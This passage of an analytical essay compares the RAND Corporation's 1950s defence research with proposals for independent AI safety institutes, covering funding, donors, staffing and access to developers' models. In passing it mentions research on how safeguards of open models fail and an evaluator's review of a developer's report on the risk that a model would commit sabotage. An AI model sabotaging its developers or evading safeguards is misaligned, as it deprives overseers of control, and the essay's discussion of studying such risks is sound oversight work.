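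RAND kept working on satellites while most officials took little notice, and it delivered a dozen more reports in February 1947. In a follow-up paper quoted by Invention and Technology, the analyst James Lipp warned of the "consternation and admiration" Americans would feel if another nation launched a satellite first. Project Feed Back, RAND's 1954 study of a reconnaissance satellite, drew on nearly 200 named researchers and became the blueprint for the Lockheed contract.

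That satellite was supposed to send television pictures to the ground, which proved very difficult. Richard Raymond of RAND suggested using ordinary photographic film instead and dropping it from orbit for an aircraft to catch. The Air Force objected that this would be too slow. Then the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and by early 1958 the government was working hard on Corona, a secret film-return satellite under the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

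Sputnik did more than RAND's briefings to create demand for a satellite. But by then Lockheed had a programme to adapt, and balloon projects had tested the cameras and the mid-air recovery. Starting from nothing in October 1957 would have been much harder, so the satellite is RAND's best example of the value of research that nobody urgently wants.

### Who asked for the base study?

RAND's publications give different impressions of what the Air Force asked in 1951. RAND's 1956 report describes the research as a study of how effective the bomber force would be under atomic attack, begun "to answer questions posed by the Air Staff". Read literally, this suggests that officers already wanted to know whether their bombers would survive. But Builder, in the anniversary volume, and Invention and Technology describe a request for the best places to base the bombers, made on the assumption that they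 would take off before Soviet bombs arrived.

The 1956 report may describe what the study became rather than what the officers had requested. Its authors also had a reason to credit the Air Force, since they wanted it to pay for their programme. But they were writing five years after the request, while Builder was writing 45 years after it. The original request would be better evidence than either account.

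RAND did not study the bases against its sponsor's wishes, and it did not claim to have invented the aim of a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. The 1956 report calls this aim the "stable intent" of American military policy in a footnote citing *Survival in the Air Age*, which the President's Air Policy Commission issued on 1 January 1948. The commission's chairman, Thomas Finletter, was Secretary of the Air Force when the base study began. A later secretary, Donald Quarles, said that even after a sudden atomic attack the force must be able to "react with devastating power".

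Officials had therefore asked for a study and agreed with its aim, yet many resisted the conclusion that their own plans would not achieve it. Wanting a force that can survive is easier than accepting that the existing one probably cannot, especially if the remedy takes money from new bombers. RAND was ahead of official demand in identifying the shortcomings of those plans, though only by about a year for the overseas bases.

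RAND also created some of the demand for its later work. By 1956 its research on protecting the bombers was addressing problems facing the Air Force's director of plans. The Air Force seems to have started asking for help with the question RAND had pressed on it three years earlier.

RAND's later work on communications shows that a sponsor can request research and still not use the results. Around 1960 the Air Force asked how its command system could survive a nuclear attack. Paul Baran, a young engineer at RAND, proposed breaking digital messages into blocks that would be routed separately through a network and reassembled at the other end. AT&T, which ran most of the telephone system, turned down the Air Force's request for a study. The Defense Department then gave such work to an agency that was not interested in digital technology. The push for what became the internet came only in 1966,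 from an official who wanted researchers to be able to exchange computer files.

### What other people worked out

Other people reached many of RAND's broad conclusions. RAND's 1956 report lists six studies related to SAC's vulnerability, three by RAND and three by the Air Force. One of the Air Force studies reviewed RAND's base study, but another examined whether North American radar could warn of a "sneak attack" on SAC. The Air Force had evidently begun to investigate the problem itself by 1954.

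That year President Eisenhower asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a panel of scientists on the danger of surprise attack. In its February 1955 report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*, the panel warned that SAC was vulnerable and called for better radar warning and more dispersed bases. It also urged the government to give the intercontinental missile the highest priority, which Eisenhower did that September. The panel foresaw a time when an attack by either superpower would destroy both.

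Killian's panel, a temporary committee, reached conclusions much like RAND's in less than a year, without a permanent staff or open-ended funding. But it is unclear whether it could have done so without RAND. The Air Force had been hearing about the base study since 1953, and RAND had briefed the Teapot Committee on missiles the same year. The panel may have been able to work quickly because others had already spent years on the calculations.

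The Gaither committee was even less independent of RAND. Eisenhower set it up in 1957 to review a proposal for fallout shelters, and its members widened the review to cover deterrence as a whole. H. Rowan Gaither, the lawyer who first led it, was a long-serving chairman of RAND's board. Wohlstetter briefed the committee, and according to RAND's anniversary volume, several leading RAND figures contributed significantly to its work.

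The committee delivered *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* in November 1957, a month after Sputnik. The committee gave priority to protecting SAC through faster reactions, dispersal and bomber shelters, and also called for many more missiles. These measures would cost about $19 billion over five years. Public fallout shelters, which the committee ranked lower, would cost another $25 billion. The advice on SAC closely resembled RAND's programme of the year before. This is better evidence that powerful people listened to RAND than that its analysis was right.

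A clearer case of two groups reaching the same idea comes from late 1951. Project Vista, a study at the California Institute of Technology that involved Oppenheimer, concluded that nuclear weapons should be used against armies on the battlefield, since bombing Soviet cities would invite the destruction of American ones. Brodie reached much the same view at RAND that winter, while working on the hydrogen bomb. American Heritage reports that Brodie and Oppenheimer had talked at least three times in February 1951, but that it is unclear whether either influenced the other.

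Brodie's and Oppenheimer's ideas were received very differently. Brodie's came with a briefing that favoured building the hydrogen bomb, and officials listened to him politely. Oppenheimer had advised against building it and later lost his security clearance. At Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954, David Griggs, the first head of RAND's physics division, testified that learning of Vista's conclusions had led him to question Oppenheimer's loyalty. Brodie's support for the bomb gave him some protection, and his place at RAND may have helped too.

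Other university scholars besides Brodie contributed without RAND's money or secrets. Kaufmann argued at Princeton in 1954 that an enemy might not believe a threat to answer every aggression with nuclear war, and he later joined RAND. Henry Kissinger, a Harvard political scientist, wrote *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) after working with a study group at the Council on Foreign Relations. RAND often hired or invited people who had already started work on the general theory elsewhere.

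### Eisenhower's doubts and the missile gap

Eisenhower accepted some of the Gaither committee's advice on SAC but refused most of the spending it proposed. He doubted that shelters could make nuclear war bearable, and reportedly told his advisers that there were not enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets. He also worried that such large military budgets would harm the economy.

Eisenhower also thought the committee had underrated American strength, because the United States and its allies could threaten the Soviet Union from many points around its borders. Wohlstetter's team would have replied that many of those points were within easy reach of Soviet bombers. But Eisenhower's argument was reasonable too, because the Soviets would have had to hit widely scattered bases at nearly the same moment, or the first explosions would have warned the rest.

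Eisenhower had better information than most of his critics. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956, but he could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. After Sputnik, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers.

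Photographs from Corona supplied much of the evidence for the new estimate. RAND's satellite research therefore helped correct an error that, by Hounshell's account, some RAND researchers had helped spread during Kennedy's campaign.

Kennedy's missile gap argument also conflicted with RAND's theory of deterrence, because it largely compared numbers. RAND's 1956 report had called matching the Soviets "plane for plane" irrelevant in the strict sense, because deterrence depended on how much of a force would survive an attack. A careful reader of the report could have believed that the Soviets had few missiles and still wanted to protect SAC, though perhaps less urgently.

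Official demand is a poor test of whether an idea is sound. Politicians became much more interested in RAND's advice around 1960, partly because they believed an incorrect figure.

### Did officials follow the strategists?

Historians disagree about how much RAND influenced policy. Fred Kaplan, whose history of the nuclear strategists was a source for American Heritage, thinks it did so a great deal. He says McNamara adopted the RAND analysts' ideas completely, at least for his first few years. He also argues that the hydrogen bomb briefings of 1952 helped win support for the weapon and for a second nuclear laboratory at Livermore, which opened that September.

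RAND started the hydrogen bomb study on its own initiative. Plesset, the physicist who proposed it, arranged for the briefings to be ready when Los Alamos told the government that the bomb was feasible. According to Kaplan, Secretary of State Dean Acheson had opposed the bomb and changed his mind after hearing Plesset. That account is hard to reconcile with January 1950, when a committee that included Acheson advised Truman to go ahead and Truman ordered the work to continue. The briefings may have sped up the work, but Truman had made the main decision two years earlier.

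Kaplan reports that officials accepted only parts of the briefings. The estimates of destruction stunned them, and many liked the idea of using hydrogen bombs to stop the Soviet army. Few accepted Brodie's most important point, that bombing the Soviet Union no longer served any purpose.

This fits Kuklick's argument in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the most influential thinkers, such as Kissinger, understood how politics and power affect policy. Many other brilliant people had a minor role, providing "at best, a rationale for policies adopted for political reasons", as his publisher summarises it. The book covers about 1945 to 1976, according to a review by the Independent Institute, so his verdict applies to the Vietnam War as well as RAND's early years and may fit one period better than the other.

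Similar doubts appear in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Ron Robin's book about Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, a historian at RAND. One contributor argued that support for counterforce strategy owed more to worries about massive retaliation, the policy of threatening a huge nuclear response to aggression, than to Wohlstetter's theories. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, observed that many people who shared the Wohlstetters' view of a dangerous world had never been exposed to their work. He was discussing a later generation of officials, but officials in the 1950s could also have agreed with RAND without having learned anything from it.

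The political scientist Michael Desch takes a middle position in *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* (2019). He finds that social science sometimes affected nuclear strategy directly, but more often gave presidents and senior officials a way of thinking about what nuclear weapons could do for them in a confrontation. Such influence would leave few traces in war plans, and it is hard to disprove because almost any cautious decision could be a sign of it.

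In "Strategic Thought in America, 1952–1966", Trachtenberg pays more attention to where the ideas came from. He describes how strategists tried to work out how a country could use the threat of a war that would destroy it, a problem the hydrogen bomb had created. Some looked for ways to limit and control a nuclear war, while others tried to make the balance stable so that neither side would start one. He also thinks they paid too little attention to the political disputes that might lead to war. If the weapon itself led people to these ideas, that would help explain why Brodie and Oppenheimer reached similar conclusions at about the same time, and it would be harder to credit the ideas to RAND's institutional form.

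The strongest evidence of RAND's influence is decisions that officials would probably have made differently without it. The Air Force planned to launch Atlas missiles from above ground until RAND's Harry Rowen made the case for underground silos. No politician needed silos to justify some other decision, so Kuklick's argument has little force here, though it has more on larger questions such as whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Even Kaplan concedes that policymakers shrank from applying the theories when they considered doing so in a real crisis.

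### Institutes like RAND

If RAND's ideas had come from its organisational form, other institutes with the same form should have done comparably well. Hounshell quotes a list of defence research organisations that followed RAND's model, but some of them had older origins and most did narrower work.

| Institute | Origin | Main client | First main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Naval Analyses | Formed in 1962 around a group founded in 1942 | Navy | Operations research for the fleet |
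| Research Analysis Corporation | Formed in 1961 to replace a Johns Hopkins office founded in 1948 | Army | Operations research for the Army |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Founded by universities in 1956 | Defense Secretary's office and Joint Chiefs | Evaluating weapons for the Joint Chiefs |
| System Development Corporation | Split from RAND in 1957 | Air Force | Training and programming for air defence |
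| Mitre | Split from an MIT laboratory in 1958 | Air Force | Engineering for air defence |

The Navy's group was four years older than Project RAND, so it almost certainly did not begin as an imitation. Like RAND, it had civilian scientists and a steady military sponsor, but it concentrated on how to use existing ships and aircraft. RAND may have produced more theory because its contract was broader. The Navy also had a much smaller part in planning nuclear war until Polaris, so its analysts had less reason to study deterrence.

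The Johns Hopkins office is the closest comparison, because the Army set it up in the year RAND became independent. In 1951 its researchers studied racially integrated units in the Korean War, and their findings helped to persuade the Army to end segregation. The result was important and many officers did not want to hear it, yet few people now cite the office as a model. After repeated disputes with the office's director, the Army ended the arrangement with the university in 1961 and moved the work to the Research Analysis Corporation. The office evidently had less bargaining power than RAND, since the Air Force backed down a year later when Collbohm threatened to close RAND.

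The Institute for Defense Analyses had closer access to top officials than RAND did, but it spent much of its time answering their questions. It supplied analysts to the Joint Chiefs' Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which completed a large study of strategic weapons in December 1960. The group examined whether the forces and their commanders would survive an attack, and McNamara heard a briefing on the results in his first weeks in office. By then RAND had been making similar arguments for seven years and had defined much of the problem.

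Hounshell's judgement that none of the imitators equalled RAND is probably right by his own standards, which include producing new knowledge and influencing the social sciences. But he studied RAND in detail and the others hardly at all. An institute that spent its time giving admirals good secret advice would do badly by those standards even if it served the Navy well. The Urban Institute, which the government created in the 1960s on RAND's model to study social problems, is even harder to compare with RAND.

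RAND's managers also kept it out of the kind of work that several of these institutes existed to do. After the missile reports of 1954, senior officials and Air Force officers asked Collbohm whether RAND would take on the systems engineering for the intercontinental missile. He refused because he thought it would change RAND unacceptably, though Augenstein recalled that some colleagues thought he was overstating the effect. The Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation took the job. When RAND's air defence simulations grew into a large, routine training programme, RAND moved them into the System Development Corporation. Mitre could not have given up routine engineering like this, because the Air Force paid it to do that work.

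## Funding, independence and staffing in AI safety institutes

RAND could hand routine engineering to other organisations because the Air Force paid it to think about broader problems. Governments today mostly pay AI safety institutes to test new models. Wallsten thinks these institutes concentrate on testing because it gives them results they can measure and report. He proposes an institute with no testing role, whose scholars would study how developers and governments compete and which rules would still work when companies found them inconvenient.

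### A small institute with an endowment

Wallsten argues that people who work on AI governance lack shared concepts. By his count, they use "AI safety" to mean at least four things: making systems pursue the goals people intend, testing them for dangerous capabilities, making them reliable in use, and designing institutions to govern their developers. He thinks international summits have failed partly because countries had not agreed on the questions.

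Wallsten also bases his case on the weaknesses of existing bodies. A new administration can change an agency's purpose, and a university can close a research centre. The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded and help fund, tends to produce guidance that all its members can accept. An institute with a single donor may not survive if that donor loses interest. He therefore wants a freestanding institute with its own board, preferably far from Washington or Brussels.

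At full size, the institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and twelve other staff. It would also host 20 to 30 visitors a year, for three to six months each. The scholars would choose their own topics, with no programme directors above them. The institute would cost $11.6 million a year, of which $4.8 million would go directly to research.

To pay for this, Wallsten suggests that frontier AI developers give $250 million to an irrevocable trust. Spending 5 percent of it a year would provide $12.5 million annually. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no right to take the money back, so they could not punish the institute for a report they disliked. He cites as a precedent the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through a $280 million trust of the same kind.

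The plan is weakest in the years before the endowment exists. Wallsten would start with money from two or three developers and one or two foundations, then use the early research to attract larger donors. He warns that founders influence an institution most when they create it. The scholars would therefore depend most on donors while choosing their first topics.

The endowment might also never arrive. Wallsten's detailed budget includes no endowment income. He suggests combining donations, government grants and membership fees instead. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre that he treats as a model, hoped for a $300 million endowment. Forty years later, the institute runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and often has a deficit.

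RAND spent more than two years inside Douglas Aircraft, although Wallsten says it was freestanding from the start. He describes Schelling, Wohlstetter, Brodie and Kahn as peers pursuing their own questions. That fits Schelling's year at RAND but not the air base study, which a team carried out at the Air Force's request, using the Air Force's secret plans. An institute of independent scholars would be better suited to work like Schelling's than to work like the air base study.

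### Reasons it might fail

Wallsten lists several objections to his own plan. One is that heavy regulation of AI could protect large companies from new competitors. Another is that some goals may be unachievable, because controlling AI could mean controlling computing in general. Both are objections to governing AI badly, and the scholars in his plan could study them.

Others think governments should adapt institutions that already work, such as those for aviation safety. Wallsten concedes that if they are right, his plan is "not merely premature but misdirected". He replies that nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know which institutions to adapt.

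A related objection is that several institutes would be better than one. He answers that there are too few experts to spread around, and that nuclear strategy came mainly from a single institute. The history only partly supports him, since Brodie, Schelling and Killian's panel all did important work outside RAND.

The hardest objection is that AI may not present a single problem for an institute to solve. Nuclear weapons threatened cities in a way anyone could understand, whereas the risks of AI are varied and mixed up with its benefits. Wallsten says the aim of preventing catastrophic war disciplined all of RAND's research. But RAND's researchers started with air warfare in general and focused on preventing war only after several years, so a new institute might not need a well-defined problem at the start.

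Wallsten's fallback argument compares costs. An unnecessary institute would cost its donors about $12 million a year, while lacking concepts that governments turn out to need could cost far more. Suppose the institute runs for ten years at a cost of $120 million and has a 5 percent chance of producing such concepts. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if those concepts are worth more than $2.4 billion. That seems possible, but the 5 percent is a guess, and RAND's single success is not enough to estimate the real chance. The same money might also achieve more at an existing institute.

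He proposes that the founders change the institute's design or abandon it if its research has not informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years. RAND might have struggled to pass this test in 1951, before its work on the air bases had produced results, though its smaller studies may have helped the Air Force. If an institute funded through an irrevocable trust failed this test, its donors could not close it, so the trustees would have to vote to close it themselves.

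### What has changed since the 1950s

Prasad and Schneider, writing in *Asterisk* magazine, think the main reason RAND's circumstances cannot return is that the armed services no longer write "massive blank checks" to think tanks. In 1950 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied more than 90 percent of federal research money, and much of it went to basic research with no immediate military use.

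They are probably right about the military, but philanthropists now have comparable sums. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, estimates that the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, spent $400 million on AI safety in 2025 and will spend $1 billion in 2026. Wallsten's institute would cost about 1 percent of that each year.

Wallsten wants several sources of income so that no donor can close the institute by leaving, but Prasad and Schneider blame RAND's decline largely on its growing number of sponsors. A large endowment would avoid both problems. Without one, the founders will have to choose between depending on one donor and spending much of their time satisfying several.

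A broader doubt is whether nuclear history can teach anything about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Their authors see several important differences:

- Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy.
- Inspectors can find uranium and plutonium more easily than software.
- Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI.
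- Countries broadly agreed about the danger after Hiroshima, but they disagree about the risks of AI.

Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful as a source of concepts, warnings about failed policies and examples of ambitious ones. One group of researchers adapted nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival countries refrain from racing towards superhuman AI because each could sabotage the other's project. Another group combined models of arms races with models of competition for patents, and found that spending more on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

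The works Hatz reviewed also acknowledge that there is only one nuclear history, which cannot be rerun. AI may change so quickly that a different period of that history becomes more relevant while researchers are still studying the first.

Most of these differences affect whether nuclear theories and treaties suit AI, but have little bearing on whether steady funding and a mixed staff help researchers. Wallsten notes that the game theory of the 1950s mostly dealt with two players, while AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies, so even a well-run institute might not find a theory as neat as deterrence. The role of private companies affects funding more directly. In 1950 one government service had the bombers, the data about them and the money to pay for research. No single organisation today has the AI equivalent of all three as well as a duty to the public.

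### Who pays for AI safety institutes now

The US government's testing centre has changed its name twice since 2023. It began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Wallsten, the commerce secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

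The centre kept testing models after it was renamed. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to match the commerce secretary's directives, which shows that the secretary set its agenda.

The centre's position then worsened, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials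 to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

Supporters of closer ties between CAISSI and the White House told the Associated Press that the move might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. RAND's contract gave it some protection from such pressure, because the Air Force headquarters that supervised it was separate from the bomber command it criticised. CAISSI, by contrast, is moving closer to the politicians who decide how strictly to regulate AI.

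The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also belongs to a government department. Wallsten's claim that it suffered "a similar fate" to the American one seems exaggerated. The new name suggested a narrower remit, but the institute still has a large budget for this kind of work. The Associated Press puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year, less than the £100 million Wallsten lists.

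Wallsten praises work done outside government by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He says METR's comparison of company safety policies is valuable but was done by a small team, and that GovAI relies on short grants. METR also needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that companies can stop using evaluators or limit their access.

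The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford shows that money alone does not protect a research group from closure. FHI, which studied long-term risks from AI and other technologies, won a grant of up to £13.3 million in 2018. According to Wallsten, the philosophy faculty that housed it stopped it from raising funds in 2020, declined to renew staff contracts in 2023, and closed it in April 2024. FHI blamed administrative friction, while some accounts also mention controversies about its director.

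| Institute | Who pays | For how long | Who sets the agenda | What the funder or host can do about unwelcome work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND in the 1950s | Mainly the Air Force | Continuing contract | RAND and the Air Force | Freeze the budget or seek new terms |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | While ministers support it | Its government department | Cut its budget or narrow its remit |
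| CAISSI | US government | While Congress funds it | Commerce Department and White House | Replace its leaders or withhold its reports |
| FHI, until 2024 | Mostly philanthropists | Length of each grant | Its researchers, within university rules | Stop it hiring or raising money |
| RAND's AI centre | Largely donors | Length of each gift | Largely RAND | Decline to give again |
| Proposed institute | An endowment, if it can raise one | Indefinitely | Individual scholars | Nothing, once it has the money |

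The last column describes powers rather than known reprisals. Neither CAISSI's silence nor FHI's closure is clearly linked to a particular finding. But a funder with these powers may never need to use them if researchers avoid topics that might provoke it.

### The dispute over RAND's donors

RAND now has an AI centre, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Its researchers study subjects including the security of AI systems, the computing power they need, and their possible use in making biological weapons. RAND says much of this research is "independently initiated and supported by donors".

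One of those donors, Open Philanthropy, has caused controversy. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $5.5 million for RAND to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, followed by $10.5 million in October 2023. Matheny used the gifts for a research fund, a training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre on China. Later gifts included $6 million for the centre that preceded CAST, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*, and $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

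In late 2023 Politico reported that RAND researchers had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarises the claims. Matheny and a senior RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had both worked in the Biden White House and had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Critics quoted in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* thought effective altruists paid too much attention to possible catastrophes. Members of Congress warned NIST about a planned partnership with RAND, and some RAND staff questioned the donations.

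The funder also had links to Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. VentureBeat noted that Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by then.

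DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted a RAND spokesman as replying that RAND exists to research important topics and share what it learns. This does not answer the critics' main question, which was why RAND chose those topics. The critics did not show that RAND had changed a finding to please a donor. Their case against RAND's independence is stronger on its choice of topics than on its conclusions, as it was when the Air Force funded RAND.

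The terms of the gifts left Matheny at least as free as the 1946 contract had left RAND's first managers. But Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security, and a funder that can choose a leader whose judgement it trusts has little need to specify the research.

RAND as a whole could survive without these donors, but CAST depends on donors much more than the rest of RAND does. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, contributions made up $59.2 million, or 13 percent, of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 financial year. The federal government supplied about 71 percent, including 12 percent from the Air Force.

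An independent AI safety institute would have trouble finding enough donors to avoid relying on a single one. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the listed funders' AI safety spending in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 56 percent in 2026 because other funders are growing. These are rough estimates, and some grants appear twice.

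### Who could take the Air Force's place?

The Air Force flew the bombers, supplied the data, paid for RAND's criticism and could act on it. Frontier AI developers come closest to this position. They run the most capable systems, know the most about them and have plenty of money. A developer that learns its models are easy to steal can benefit by fixing the problem, much as the Air Force could when it learned that its bombers were exposed.

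But a developer also makes and sells the technology, so it has the same conflict of interest that RAND left Douglas to escape. If a developer delayed a model on an institute's advice, it would lose sales and a competitor might gain them. Wallsten writes that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up a commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, and cited competition as a reason. A company that changes its own policy under this pressure might also ignore an outside institute, or stop paying it.

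A foundation that owns part of a developer has a similar conflict. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, after spending nothing in 2025. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the team in charge of this work. The foundation could pay for Wallsten's whole endowment with one year's grants, but the institute would then owe its existence to the success of a company it was supposed to study.

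Governments can act on advice by passing laws or refusing to buy unsafe systems. But they don't train the leading models, and they may want their own country's developers to win. They can also be harsh with suppliers who object to their plans. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after contract negotiations failed, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons.

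The dispute resembles the one in 1962, when the Air Force gave in to RAND over the terms of its contract. It shows that a valuable supplier can still lose this kind of argument, but not how the Pentagon would react to an unwelcome study, because Anthropic was selling a product rather than research. The British government may find criticism easier to accept because Britain has less at stake in frontier AI, but it also has less power over American companies.

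Philanthropists who own no shares in an AI developer have the least to lose from an unwelcome finding about its models, so they are best placed to fund research that might produce one. But they cannot supply the data or change how anyone builds AI. RAND's analysts could brief the officers who had requested the air base study, whereas scholars funded by a donor would first have to persuade somebody to listen. Wallsten budgets for one person to track upcoming decisions and get research to the people making them.

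A new institute would probably need several partners to do what the Air Force did for RAND. Donors could provide the money, developers the information and governments the power to act. The institute would depend less on any single client, but it could lose its influence if developers or governments stopped cooperating.

### Pay, disciplines and training

RAND could outbid its rivals for young researchers, as it did for Andrew Marshall in 1949. Wallsten, by contrast, expects his proposed institute to pay less than industry. He budgets $200,000 to $300,000 for each senior scholar, including benefits. If benefits add 25 percent to a salary, the average senior scholar would earn a salary of about $200,000. Postdoctoral researchers would cost $100,000 to $150,000 each, and the director would receive $500,000.

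He hopes that interesting colleagues, freedom from teaching and the importance of the work will make up for the lower pay. These may be enough for an economist or political scientist who would otherwise work at a university, but they are less likely to attract machine learning researchers, whom developers want most. The UK institute has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. CAISI is less able to compete. At $250,000 a person, its budget would employ 40 people, with nothing left for computers or offices.

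Visitors would help Wallsten's institute get around this problem. They would receive $50,000 to $75,000 for a stay of three to six months and could keep their permanent jobs. RAND used summer visitors and consultants, including Schelling, in the same way.

The institute would also be very small for the range of subjects it was meant to cover. Wallsten wants economists, computer scientists, game theorists, international relations scholars, military strategists and AI safety researchers, but fourteen scholars would allow only two or three from each field. RAND had about 200 staff when it became independent. He acknowledges that mixing disciplines often fails, citing a study of six university centres where most researchers remained loosely connected individuals. Four people wrote the air base study, so a small team can be enough for one problem, but they could ask many other specialists at RAND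 for help. CAST can likewise draw on researchers from the rest of RAND today.

Early RAND called itself a "university without students", and Prasad and Schneider see the graduate school it founded in 1970 as a sign that it was losing its focus. AI safety institutes may need to train people more than early RAND did. RAND began when thousands of scientists were leaving war work, whereas Wallsten describes today's supply of experts in AI governance as thin. CAST takes students from RAND's graduate school, and Open Philanthropy's gifts helped pay for both the school and a separate training programme in technology policy. Newcomers can also start outside an institute. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and began making small grants in 2026.

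CAST is also trying to reduce its need for human researchers. RAND says it is developing "AI analysts" to do the centre's research faster and on a larger scale. If they work well, the centre could do more without matching developers' salaries. But if the centre builds them on commercial models, some of its analysis of AI developers will depend on those developers' products.

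## Access, publication and time in AI safety research

Wallsten's institute would take developers' money through a trust but would not ask to see their models. He notes that Los Alamos built the bomb while RAND developed strategy for a world with nuclear weapons, and that Schelling and Wohlstetter "did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory". They needed some broad facts, such as how destructive the weapons were, how fast they could arrive and what each side stood to gain or lose. He thinks scholars can likewise study competition in AI without inspecting models or training data, and so without relying on the goodwill of companies they might need to criticise.

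### What RAND's strategists had to know

The claim fits Schelling well. His 1958 paper on surprise attack rested on things any newspaper reader knew: both sides had nuclear bombers, striking first might bring an advantage, and a warning could be false.

It fits Wohlstetter less well, because some of the broad facts on Wallsten's list were secret. RAND's analysts did not need uranium, but many of them needed classified data. The air base study and Augenstein's missile report both depended on it.

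The closest equivalents in AI are how capable the unreleased models are and how much they speed up their developers' research. These facts matter to a strategist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to pause for four months to make a model safer. If the rival works at the usual pace, the developer will still be two months ahead when it resumes. If the rival's own AI has doubled its research speed, the rival will do eight months' work during the pause and end up two months ahead. An outsider can do this calculation, but only people inside the rival company know which case applies.

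Developers' public statements don't settle such questions. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed the danger from AI that automates AI research, partly by surveying how people inside the company used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of faster research. An outsider without that evidence could have seen some of the argument's weaknesses, but could not have told whether its conclusion was true.

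Outside researchers can experiment on some of the AI systems they study, an advantage that university physicists in the 1950s did not have with hydrogen bombs. Anyone can download the models that Meta and several Chinese companies have released, and researchers can use them to study how safeguards fail. The results may not carry over to stronger models that developers keep private.

| Question | What an answer requires |
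|---|---|
| How might a race between developers affect safety? | Mostly public information, apart from the size of each lead |
| Does a company's safety policy permit dangerous decisions? | The published policy |
| Did the company follow its policy? | Internal records and interviews |
| Could countries check a limit on large training runs? | Data on chips, electricity and cloud computing, from suppliers and governments |
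| What can an unreleased model do? | Use of the model |
| Why did a model misbehave? | Transcripts, training data and earlier versions of the model |

Wallsten cites a study by Sam Coggins and colleagues of OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They found from the text alone that the chief executive can override safety decisions, but they would have needed OpenAI's records to find out whether he had ever done so.

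Wallsten's argument is weakest on accidents. He wants the institute to investigate failures and establish facts that all sides can accept, and he says it could do this without access to proprietary models or training data. A serious incident in July 2026 tested that claim.

### The investigation at OpenAI

Some outsiders already had limited access. The American government's testing centre had evaluated unreleased models, and METR had seen private versions of developers' documents. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that one of its models would commit sabotage, and described what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

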